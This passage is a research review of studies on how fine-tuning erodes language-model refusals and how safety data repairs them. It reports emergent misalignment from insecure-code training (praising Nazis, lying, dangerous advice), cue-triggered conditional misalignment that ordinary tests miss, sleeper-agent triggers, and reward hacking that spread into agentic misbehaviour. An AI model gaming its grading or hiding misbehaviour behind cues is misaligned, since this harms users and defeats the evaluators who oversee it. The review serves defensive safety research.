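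Random selection helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the choice of examples. Average task scores were higher than with standard training for both Qwen models and about equal for Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

The method adds 51% to the computation, far more than 5% extra data does. It also doesn't prevent all erosion, since Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from a starting value of only 2.1%. The advantage may not hold everywhere, because *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports a conflicting result.

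Bach and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, but it barely helped, and Qwen2.5-7B still had an attack success rate of 33.5%. Kaczér and colleagues got a good result with a KL penalty, but the two groups were trying to prevent different things. A penalty computed on the training data can stop a model from learning bad answers in that data. If the data are harmless, the penalty may do little to protect refusals, because it isn't applied to the model's answers to harmful requests.

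### Training on harmful data while keeping refusals

The hardest case for mixing is a dataset that is harmful throughout. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, trained five models on 300 harmful examples each and tested them on requests for malicious code. Their defense, SAFEHOLD, uses eight fixed harmful prompts and one refusal text, which the provider chooses before seeing the customer's data. Every update minimizes

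L = L_customer + 0.6 · L_anchor + 1.0 · L_path

L_customer is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. L_anchor is the KL divergence between the current and original models' predictions for the first token of the answer to each of the eight prompts. L_path is the average loss on the whole refusal text.

The last term is there because a model can begin with a refusal and then comply anyway. Tian and colleagues looked at 32 requests for which one model fine-tuned on harmful data had at least a 0.9 probability of opening with a refusal. The model still produced harmful content for 22 of them. Protecting only the first token, with L_anchor alone, gave an average attack success rate of 71.91%, compared with 23.05% for the full method and 95.08% with no defense.

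The original models' probability of opening with a refusal was between 0.52 and 0.92, depending on the model. Undefended training lowered it to between 0.03 and 0.07, while training with SAFEHOLD lowered it only to between 0.34 and 0.77. Tian and colleagues describe this as recovering 63% to 83% of the lost probability. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probability was 0.86 originally, 0.05 after undefended training and 0.59 with SAFEHOLD, which gives (0.59 − 0.05) / (0.86 − 0.05), or about 67%. The percentage measures how much of the loss the defense prevented, because the undefended and defended models are separate copies and no model lost its refusals and then regained them.

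Eight safety examples also require more processing than a single pass through them would, because the model trains on all eight each time it trains on one of the customer's examples. Over 600 updates, it processes 4,800 safety examples and 600 harmful ones.

Some of the other results call for caution. The original models already had an average attack success rate of 52.03% on these tests, so SAFEHOLD improved their safety behavior rather than just preserving it. Strangely, the undefended models fulfilled nearly all harmful requests yet refused 59% of harmless ones. With SAFEHOLD, models refused only 2.73% of harmless requests. The results also depend heavily on the weights in the formula. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, average attack success was about 35% with the standard weight on L_path, but 70% with half that weight and 59% with double. The best weights might differ for other models, so a provider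 would have to find good ones for its own.

### What prevention requires

These experiments measure what prevention requires of developers who control the training and know which behavior they want to keep. SAFEHOLD worked on data that were entirely harmful, so these developers don't need to recognize harmful data. They do need to decide in advance which training runs to protect, and it is difficult to predict which runs will weaken safety. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on seven chat models. Data for specific tasks mostly did little damage, but a mathematics dataset weakened one model's refusals by 23 to 35 points. Changing only the random seed could shift the share of harmful requests fulfilled by as much as 26 points. In *DataRx*, task data did more damage at a higher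 learning rate, which a developer might well choose because it also improved task accuracy.

Protection adds only 5% to the cost of a run, so a developer could protect every run. The remaining difficulty is choosing the examples. Bianchi and colleagues found that safety examples written as questions gave weaker protection against harmful instructions, even when the subject matter was the same. The selection method used by Kaczér and colleagues was less sensitive to such differences. They used models misaligned by bad legal, medical and security advice to pick data that also protected against insecure code. But they still had to know what misalignment looked like, and developers won't add examples to protect a behavior they don't expect to change.

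Mixing in safety examples also has no effect when the developer isn't running the training. Someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it on unscreened data and leave the safety examples out. Nor does mixing help when drift happens without training. The coding agent studied by Shao and colleagues drifted through its memory, with no weight updates, so there was no training data to add safety examples to.

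Tian and colleagues provide the closest evidence here on drift that a developer notices only later. They compared SAFEHOLD with SafeMERGE, which merges layers of the fine-tuned model with safety-trained weights after training. The average attack success rate was 82.75% with SafeMERGE and 23.05% with SAFEHOLD. This covers only one repair method, and the researchers who implemented it were testing it against their own. Repair with safety examples may do much better, because in the simple balance above, a safety example pushes hardest on a model that has almost stopped refusing.

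## Experiments that restore refusals after they are lost

Safety examples have an advantage when developers use them in a separate repair instead of mixing them into other data. In the simple balance used for mixing, safety examples push a model that refuses 5% of harmful requests 19 times as strongly as one that refuses 95%, and during a repair no other data push the opposite way. Repair might therefore need far fewer examples than mixing, and several experiments from 2026 found that it does. In other experiments, repair recovered only part of the lost safety, and some of the most effective repairs also made models refuse harmless requests.

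### One refusal, ten updates

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples, then repaired them with a single example, the smallest possible dataset. The example was a question about getting around security checks, answered by a short refusal. They trained on it for ten epochs, or passes through the data, which with one example means ten updates to the weights. The table gives attack success rates.

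| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Heavier damage didn't make the repair harder. After training on 1,000 harmful examples, Llama's attack success rate was 99.4%, and training on the same refusal brought it back to 0. The repair also worked when the harmful data included a harmful answer to the question used in the repair. Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs. For GPT-4.1, the researchers used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires, and the model's attack success rate fell from 96.4% to 0. They attribute the speed to different refusals pushing the weights in nearly the same few directions.

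Mixing equal numbers of safety and harmful examples into the training data only partly protected GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models and tests differ, but the gap is in the direction expected from the simple balance.

The one-example repair hardly changed the models' usefulness. Zhang, He and colleagues also fine-tuned models on database queries, mathematics problems or dialogue summaries, with and without harmful examples added, and the repair lowered performance on these tasks by at most 0.3 points. Adding more safety examples barely improved safety and noticeably lowered task accuracy.

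The repair took 0.02 GPU-hours on Llama-2-7B-Chat, or a little over a minute. Training on database queries had damaged that model only mildly, leaving it with an attack success rate of 15.4%. On the same model, DirectionAlign, a 2025 method that resets some of the fine-tuned weights to their earlier values, took 1.33 GPU-hours and lowered the attack success rate to 2.1%. Zhang, He and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and DirectionAlign's developers might have got better results with it.

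All three models in the table ended up refusing more than they did originally. Mistral fulfilled 23.6% of the harmful requests before anyone tampered with it and 16.4% after the repair. A developer may welcome the extra refusals, but they also show that the single-example repair moves a model toward refusal in general rather than just restoring its original behavior.

### Repair after harmless training

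*When Safety Routing Breaks* tests whether refusals can be restored after fine-tuning on harmless data, which is how many developers' models lose them. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples, until neither model fulfilled any of the test requests. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the attack success rate to between 59.6% and 85.7%, and ten safety examples brought it back to 0. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, the rate was between 57.6% and 74.8%, and 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

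Repair also took fewer training steps. With the published batch sizes and five epochs, training on the 100 Alpaca examples takes 25 updates and training on the 5,000 takes 1,250. With the settings given for repair, training on ten safety examples takes about 10 updates and training on 50 takes about 35, at a fifth of the learning rate used for Alpaca.

This comparison is somewhat unfair because Alpaca has nothing to do with refusals and erodes them as a side effect. Harmful examples erode refusals much more efficiently. Qi and colleagues eroded Llama-2's refusals with only ten such examples and five updates, while the one-refusal repair took ten updates. On these figures, erosion and repair take roughly the same amount of training when both datasets target refusals, but repair takes clearly less when the erosion came from harmless data.

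Refusals were also easier to restore than lost capabilities. For the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 66.5% to 30.6%, where guessing would give about 25%. The repair made the model refuse harmful requests again but raised its MMLU score only to 32.7%. In two of the eight repairs, scores on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, fell by a further 10.6 and 13.0 points. Both models had received the larger amount of extra safety training and then full fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters had lost much less, and the repair barely changed their scores.

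### Repairs that fell short

Restoring refusals is harder for a company that downloads a model from an unknown third party, since it may not know how someone removed them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, simulated this situation with four models and six fine-tuning methods. Their harmful dataset had 390 examples in 13 categories. Fine-tuning with LoRA on one example from each category was enough to make three of the models much less safe.

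Google's Gemma-2-9B-it was the exception. Even with all 390 examples, none of the four supervised adapter methods raised its share of unsafe answers above 11%. But ORPO, which trains a model to imitate a preferred answer and favor it over a rejected one, raised that share from 2% to 80%.

To repair models, Zhang, Li and colleagues used 500 pairs of answers from one public dataset of human preferences and 950 from another. In one test, they used ORPO both to damage Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to repair it with the 500 pairs. The share of its answers that were unsafe rose from 35% to 74% after the damage and fell to 63% after the repair, which reversed little more than a quarter of the increase. The 950 pairs worked better, but repair was still often partial across the different methods. DPO was generally the most effective repair method, except on models damaged with LoRA or its compressed variant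 QLoRA, but it also reduced usefulness the most.

One LoRA repair also cut Llama's average score on four ordinary tests from 77.5 to 55.8. The researchers attributed the drop to a loss of instruction-following, which they had already seen when using LoRA to damage the model. In one of those damaging runs, more than a fifth of its answers to a reading test weren't in the required format. Some of the apparent loss of ability may therefore be a failure to follow the format, which would still annoy users.

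Several versions of Gemma had stayed safe despite the harmful training. When Zhang, Li and colleagues applied their repair to these models anyway, LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO made them less safe. Training on other safety data can also have this effect. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on SafeChain, a public set of safe answers written by a larger model, and the share of harmful responses to one set of harmful requests rose from 8.3% to 41.2%. If a model is already stricter than the examples, training on them can make it less strict. A developer who repairs every model as a precaution could therefore make some of them less safe.

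The type of data probably explains much of the difference between these results and the one-refusal repair. In a preference dataset, the preferred answer only has to be less harmful than the rejected one, so it may not be a refusal. In an experiment with several rounds of damage and repair, Zhang, Li and colleagues got the best repair from their own harmful examples with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. These swapped examples contain explicit refusals, as do the repair examples in the two more successful studies. The swapped examples also cover the same questions as the harmful ones, an advantage that a company repairing an unknown model wouldn't have.

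### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The extra training that teaches them to do this is meant to improve their performance on tasks such as mathematics, but it can also weaken refusals. Developers then have to restore refusals without damaging the reasoning that the training improved.

Some of the lost safety may be recoverable without changing the model's weights. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns written reasoning on or off, and Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes in both modes in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 31.7% of final answers to harmful requests were unsafe with reasoning off and 40.8% with it on. The difference was smaller in the other sizes, and at 8 billion parameters it was 1.7 points and not statistically significant.

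When restoring refusals requires changing the weights, a few examples can again have a large effect. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, studied s1.1-7B, which responded safely to only 38.3% of harmful requests, averaged over three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, responded safely to 82.8%. For each of three safety datasets, they trained s1.1-7B on ten examples and, separately, on about 1,000. They also measured how many harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from the XSTest benchmark the model still answered.

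| Safety data | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless prompts not refused | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 100.0% | 57.8% |
| DirectRefusal, 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% | not reported |
| DirectRefusal, 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% | 18.5% |
| STAR-1, 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% | not reported |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% | 40.7% |
| R1-ACT, 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% | not reported |
| R1-ACT, 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% | 21.1% |

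Training on ten examples worked nearly as well as training on a thousand by the measure in the first column, but it also made the model refuse between 48% and 70% of the harmless prompts, none of which it had refused before. Xie and colleagues found that the model's answers often repeated stock phrases from the safety data. The full R1-ACT dataset did better because its examples train the model to assess whether a request is harmful before deciding how to respond. The ten examples taken from it were all harmful requests, so the model learned to associate that format with refusing.

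The larger datasets also badly damaged reasoning. After training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, the model's score on advanced mathematics problems fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. Xie and colleagues suspected that training on text written by other models pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the DirectRefusal examples in its own words. After training on the rewritten examples instead, the model averaged 48.7% on reasoning and 96.3% on safety.

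Training a QLoRA adapter on the rewritten examples gave the best result, with 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety. We can learn little from the matching run with the original examples, because its scores on all three safety tests are identical to the untrained model's, which suggests that the training had no effect.

Lee and colleagues also trained the model on its own text. They told a reasoning model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, then recorded its reasoning and answer. For harmless requests, they recorded its normal response. They discarded anything a separate safety classifier flagged as unsafe and trained the model on the rest without the added instruction. For Qwen3-0.6B, they compared this with training on DirectRefusal, the dataset of short fixed refusals that Xie and colleagues had used.

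| Qwen3-0.6B | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmful responses, StrongReject | Harmless prompts refused | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 68.4% | 66.5% | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| Fixed refusals | 43.9% | 11.8% | 83.6% | 40.6% |
| Self-generated data | 40.4% | 33.9% | 6.4% | 44.0% |

Training on fixed refusals made this small model refuse most of the harmless prompts. The same data caused less over-refusal in larger models, at 61.6% with 1.7 billion parameters and 32.0% with 4 billion. Self-generated data avoided nearly all over-refusal but left a lot of harmful behavior in place. Fixed refusals also reduced reasoning performance, but much less than full fine-tuning did in Xie and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because Lee and colleagues used LoRA adapters. The adapters did not prevent over-refusal in these experiments.

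Latif and colleagues tried to repair VibeThinker-3B with only 30 training prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. VibeThinker is a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B. They used evolution strategies, a method that improves a model by trial and error. In each round it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores their answers, and moves the weights toward the changes that scored well. The update is

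θ ← θ + α · [ g − λ(θ − θ₀) ]

where θ stands for the current weights, θ₀ for the weights before the repair, and g for the average of the random changes weighted by their scores. The constant α sets the size of the step, and λ sets how strongly the update pulls the model back toward θ₀. Another model scores the answers. It rewards refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, and it also penalizes harmful content in the reasoning. During training, a system prompt asks the model to be safe, which produces more good answers to learn from. The researchers removed this prompt for the final test.

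| Model | Unsafe responses, reasoning included | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.5% | not reported |
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Repaired, with the pull toward θ₀ | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Repaired, without it | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Repaired with reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The first repair made the model about as safe as the one it was built from, with one more wrong answer in 200 mathematics problems. The reinforcement learning run used 1,000 prompts and had almost no effect, but its settings differed too much for a clean comparison of the methods. Latif and colleagues ran each method only once. They also used the same model as the judge in training and in the test, so some of the improvement could be specific to how that model judges responses.

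### Erosion and repair side by side

The next table compares erosion and repair within each study. The safety column shows the share of responses that were unsafe, or of harmful requests that were fulfilled, for the original, eroded and repaired models, in that order. The first figure for s1.1-7B comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the one for VibeThinker-3B comes from Qwen2.5-3B.

| Study and model | Cause of erosion | Repair | Original → eroded → repaired | Usefulness lost in repair |
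|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful examples | 1 example, 10 updates | 1.5% → 95.5% → 0.0% | At most 0.2 points on the new task |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Llama-3.1-8B with 256 extra safety examples | 100 harmless examples, 25 updates | 10 examples, about 10 updates | 0.0% → 85.7% → 0.0% | Not reported |
| Same model | 5,000 harmless examples, 1,250 updates | 50 examples, about 35 updates | 0.0% → 74.8% → restored, no rate given | None on three tests, but earlier losses remained |
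| Zhang, Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 390 harmful examples | 500 preference pairs, 5 epochs | 35% → 74% → 63% | Slight |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | Reasoning training | 10 examples | 17.2% → 61.7% → 1.8% to 11.6% | Refused 48% to 70% of harmless prompts |
| Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B | Reasoning training | 30 prompts, 90,000 generated answers | 10.5% → 15.4% → 9.9% | 0.5 points on mathematics |
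| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | Reasoning training | Self-generated examples, 3 epochs | Unknown → 68.4% → 40.4% | 1.0 point on reasoning |

The safety figures aren't comparable between rows because the studies use different requests and judges. Before any further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a rate of 1.5% in *Safety at One Shot*, 6.2% in *When Safety Routing Breaks* and 35% in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. The 1,900 questions in the last study include requests for legal, financial and health advice, which models answer more readily than requests for malware.

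Reasoning models make measurement harder still, because they sometimes reach their length limit before giving an answer. In a separate check by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B finished only 63.8% of its responses to one set of harmful requests, and 18.3% of the finished responses were unsafe. Counting the unfinished responses as safe would have lowered that figure to 11.7%, even though they contained no refusals.

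### Why the number of examples can mislead

The number of examples used in a repair measures how much data someone has to write or collect, but it is a poor guide to computing time. The repair of VibeThinker used only thirty prompts, but it generated 90,000 answers, which another model had to score. The reinforcement learning run used over 30 times as many prompts but generated only 19,200 answers. Even the one-example repair involves ten updates.

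The count also hides the search for a good example. Zhang, He and colleagues chose theirs from 256 candidates by looking for the example whose repair would minimize

KL(original ‖ repaired) on harmful prompts + KL(fine-tuned ‖ repaired) on task prompts

plus a small technical term. The ideal example makes the model respond like the original to harmful requests and like the fine-tuned version on its new task. To calculate this, a developer needs the original model as well as samples of the harmful and task data. Someone who has the original model could simply go back to it, so the real benefit of the method is that it keeps the new skill. The company with a model from an unknown source may have none of these things.

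The choice of example mattered a good deal. On a Llama-2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, a single refusal about a specific topic lowered that rate to between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware), so even a badly chosen example removed most of the damage in this test. Three broadly worded refusals each lowered it to between 0% and 0.3%. Developers who can't run the search could perhaps reuse a general refusal that has already worked elsewhere.

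The main limit on the evidence for easy repair is that neither *Safety at One Shot* nor *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports testing for over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models repaired with one example clearly don't refuse everything, because they still wrote database queries and did well on general conversation. But a model could pass those tests and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. In a related experiment, Zhang, He and colleagues wrote the repair direction directly into the weights at different strengths. At about 1.0 to 1.2 times the standard strength, safety returned without hurting task performance, but at higher strengths the model began to refuse too many harmless requests.

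Adding harmless requests to the repair data seems to be part of the solution. After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes such requests, the model answered 81.2% of the harmless prompts. This training used 959 examples, and the model's average reasoning score fell by almost two-thirds.

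## Tests of repaired models with cues from the bad training

The repair experiments above mostly measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. Drift can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions, which refusal tests don't detect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, answering each with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. Afterwards the model behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Models trained on secure code for the same requests did not.

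The insecure-code model is a case of emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) attributes this phenomenon to characters that a model learns to imitate during pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character, because a stronger malicious character makes insecure code more probable, and this also brings out the character's other habits. If this explanation is right, repair could take as little training as the damage did, since weakening one character would remove many bad habits at once.

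### Re-alignment in 35 steps

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI started from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained one copy further on secure code and another on correct health advice. To measure misalignment, they asked 44 questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Another model checked the answers for malicious intent and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

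After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1% of answers still counted as misaligned, which was a single answer that the researchers considered ambiguous. The same number of steps on health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. The paper gives the number of secure-code examples as 120, although 35 steps of four examples would make 140. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, gives 30 steps and 120 examples. Either way, the repair used roughly a fiftieth as many examples as the 6,000 in the insecure dataset. This comparison may make repair look easier relative to the damage than it is, because fewer insecure examples might have done the same damage.

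Health advice worked, surprisingly, even though it contains no code. But at the end of the repair, the copy trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the original domain reverses more of the bad fine-tuning, while good data from elsewhere mainly stops the bad behavior from spreading. In their broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior declined, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. They say their results don't show that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

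The health-advice model answered general questions well but still had more of its old fault in programming, the subject of its bad training. A developer who tested it only with general questions would not have noticed the fault.

### One question with and without a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked systematically for this kind of leftover. They asked their models ordinary questions, then repeated the questions with some feature of the bad training data added. They call misbehavior that appears only with such a cue "conditional misalignment".

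Their simplest demonstration used recipes. In the training data, every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous and every other recipe was normal. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix with 20% poisoned recipes, it gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?" They then tried questions that mentioned the sea or fishing but not food. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of answers were misaligned. When they asked about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were, compared with 0% for the version without fishing.

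Training would produce this because a model that is malicious only around fish fits all of the data. A generally malicious model would put poison in chicken recipes too, and the normal recipes in the data train it not to. Ordinary test questions don't mention fish, so they measure only the behavior that the normal recipes taught. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which also gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions.

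In a larger experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. As a cue, they used a system prompt instructing the model to write its answer inside a Python string, which resembles a coding task. They asked eight general questions 100 times each and trained at least three models on each mix.

| Share of insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
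|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The lower row is perhaps more worrying. When 90% of the data were insecure code, the other 10%, ordinary conversation, was enough to make GPT-4o show almost no misalignment on the standard questions. Like the fast repair by Wang and colleagues, this suggests that a small amount of good data can remove the visible part of emergent misalignment. Cutting the insecure share from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o's rate of misalignment under the cue. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code.

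Inexact cues also worked. Placing a question inside the code of a web application raised the rate, and so did a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though by less. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code, and also after training on a mix that contained bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

Kaczér and colleagues had already found a hint of this limit, since their best mix hardly changed the rate of bad medical answers. Dubiński and colleagues also tested the different case of a developer who repairs a model after the bad training.

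### Good data after bad data

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then trained separate copies of the resulting model on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misalignment on ordinary questions fell substantially as the number of conversations grew, and the extra training also reduced it under the coding cue. The paper shows the rates after 100 and 1,000 conversations only in a plot. After 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41% of its answers under the coding cue were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same cue.

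A rate of 0.41% is very low, about ten misaligned answers in 2,400 if it pools all three training runs. Misalignment under the cue was concentrated in two of the eight questions, so the rate on those two would average about 1.6%. But the remaining misalignment is probably not due to chance, since a gap between cued and ordinary questions also appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 good conversations, and in a repeat that used Alpaca instructions instead of the conversations.

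For a developer choosing between mixing and later repair, the difference between the two matters more than the problem Dubiński and colleagues say they share. The 6,000 insecure-code examples made up 37.5% of the repaired model's data across its two rounds of fine-tuning, yet a model trained on a mix with only 20% insecure code misbehaved about 54 times as often under the cue. The order of the data probably explains this. Insecure examples in a mix keep reinforcing the cued behavior until training ends, whereas nothing reinforces it during a repair. Training on ordinary conversations during the repair should also shift the model's answers in coding contexts a little, because the two contexts share weights.

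This supports the main reply to the paper's warning, a reply its authors accept: good data lower the rate of misbehavior even when the cue is present. The 25.0% rate for the mix with 90% insecure code roughly indicates how bad the model was before repair. Against that baseline, a rate of 0.41% means that the repair removed about 98% of the cued misalignment.

Wang and colleagues needed about 120 examples for GPT-4o to pass their test with ordinary questions. For Dubiński and colleagues, however, 10,000 examples were not quite enough to remove the misalignment that a coding cue triggered, more than the 6,000 that had caused it. The number of examples a repair needs therefore depends heavily on which test the repaired model has to pass. But Dubiński and colleagues repaired their models with general conversations and instructions, and the comparison between secure code and health advice suggests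 that secure code might remove the cued misalignment with far fewer examples.

Rare misbehavior also takes many answers to detect. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, even a tester who knew the cue would need about 730 to have a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one. A tester who didn't know it would have to repeat this for every plausible cue. In the earlier sum for exposure time, this testing increases the time for noticing and checking.

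Whether the remaining rate is acceptable depends on how people use the model. At this rate, a service that gave a million answers a day under such a cue would produce about 4,100 misaligned ones. The true number would probably be lower, because researchers chose the eight questions to draw out bad answers and most users ask about other things.

Repair may also work less well when someone planted the cue on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave after a set trigger. That behavior could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts.

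### Chat training and agentic tasks

A case from Anthropic is closer to commercial practice. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in the grading to get a high score instead of doing the task properly. The models learned this during reinforcement learning of the kind Anthropic uses for its products, and then became more broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave them safety training based on human feedback, on chat-like prompts.

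According to Dubiński and colleagues, this training reduced misalignment to zero on tests that resembled chats. On agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks instead of just answering questions, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. The 70% figure was the worst result among several tests. At that level, a model that had misbehaved in 30% of agentic tests would still misbehave in 21%. The full set of evaluations included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

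The cue for misbehavior in this case was a whole kind of work that many customers pay for, not an odd phrase or special format. Much more of the misalignment also survived than in the repaired GPT-4o. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why, but safety training on chats has little direct effect on what a model does during a long coding task.

Inoculation prompting did better, reducing misalignment by 75% to 90%. The prompt tells the model during reinforcement learning that reward hacking is allowed, so the model can learn to hack without also learning to act like a rule-breaker. Anthropic has started to use the method in training Claude. However, it is a preventive measure that has to be in place while the model is learning to hack. A variant that trains on saved records of a model's work did worse. MacDiarmid and colleagues rewrote the records so that the prompts permitted hacking,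 then fine-tuned a model on them. Misalignment still appeared, especially on agentic tests.

Anthropic's researchers measured the 75% to 90% without the inoculation prompt, so the figure is little evidence of how the models might behave with it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that described wrong answers as expected behavior. After the training, the same prompt made the model give misaligned answers to general questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the wrong trivia answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

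Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also left it with no misalignment under similar prompts or prompts with the opposite meaning. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the misalignment rate under the original prompt to 3.1%. The rate was 6.3% when the reasoning was removed from the same answers, and 18.4% in an earlier run whose data never contained any. None of these changes brought the rate under the original prompt to zero. Anthropic's models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, which may be why the method worked well for them.

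### Corrections compared with ordinary chat

Correct health advice repaired a model that insecure code had damaged, which raises the question of what good data must contain. Tennant, Timm and colleagues thought optimism about AI might be enough. In June 2025, their paper *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* reported that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on dangerous medical advice returned to its original level of alignment after training on questions and answers drawn from optimistic essays about AI. A reader objected that they had not tried general text unrelated to AI, which might have worked just as well by overwriting the bad training.

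Epifano (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Correct, Don't Delete*, starting with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Epifano trained copies of this model for 107 more steps, each on 1,712 examples of one kind, and asked each model 56 general questions 20 times. A separate model graded each model's answers to medical questions from 0 to 100. The original model scored 85.5.

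| Repair data | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% | 75 |

Training on ordinary chat removed nearly half of the misalignment, so the reader's objection to the AI-optimism result was reasonable. Training on correct medical answers removed over 90%, in an eighth of the steps that the bad fine-tuning had taken. The correct answers worked about equally well whether or not they addressed the same questions as the bad data. Developers who know that a model was trained on bad medical advice, but don't have the exact examples, could therefore write new medical questions and answer them correctly.

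Mixing bad data with ordinary data doesn't always hide emergent misalignment. Half of Epifano's original data were ordinary chat, and the model still gave misaligned answers to more than a quarter of the general questions without any cue. The model, the bad data and the type of adapter all differed from those of Dubiński and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain the different result.

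Developers who find the bad examples before training can correct them first. Epifano retrained the model from the start after deleting or correcting part of the bad advice. Deleting half of it lowered the misalignment rate only from 28.5% to 26.3%, while correcting the same half lowered it to 14.1%. The short repair after the bad training lowered the rate to 2.4% with half as many corrected answers. As in the experiments with GPT-4o, good data worked better when it came last.

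Re-alignment may be slower than it first appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on risky financial advice, and its misalignment then dropped sharply after just 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid re-alignment disappeared. The model may have been responding partly to the change in style.

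Length is a less likely explanation for Epifano's result, because the corrected answers had to stay within 25% of the original length and the ordinary chat answers were about as long as the corrections. But this repair used more than 1,600 examples, compared with 40 in the rapid case, so it is better evidence that re-alignment works than that a few dozen examples are enough.

Epifano did not test the repaired models with cues from the bad training, and notes that conditional misalignment could affect the results. A model that gives misaligned answers to general questions 2.4% of the time might do so much more often when questions are worded like a request for medical advice. If Wang and colleagues' suggestion is right, correct medical answers are the kind of data most likely to prevent this, but an experiment would have to confirm it.

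### How far the results apply to real training

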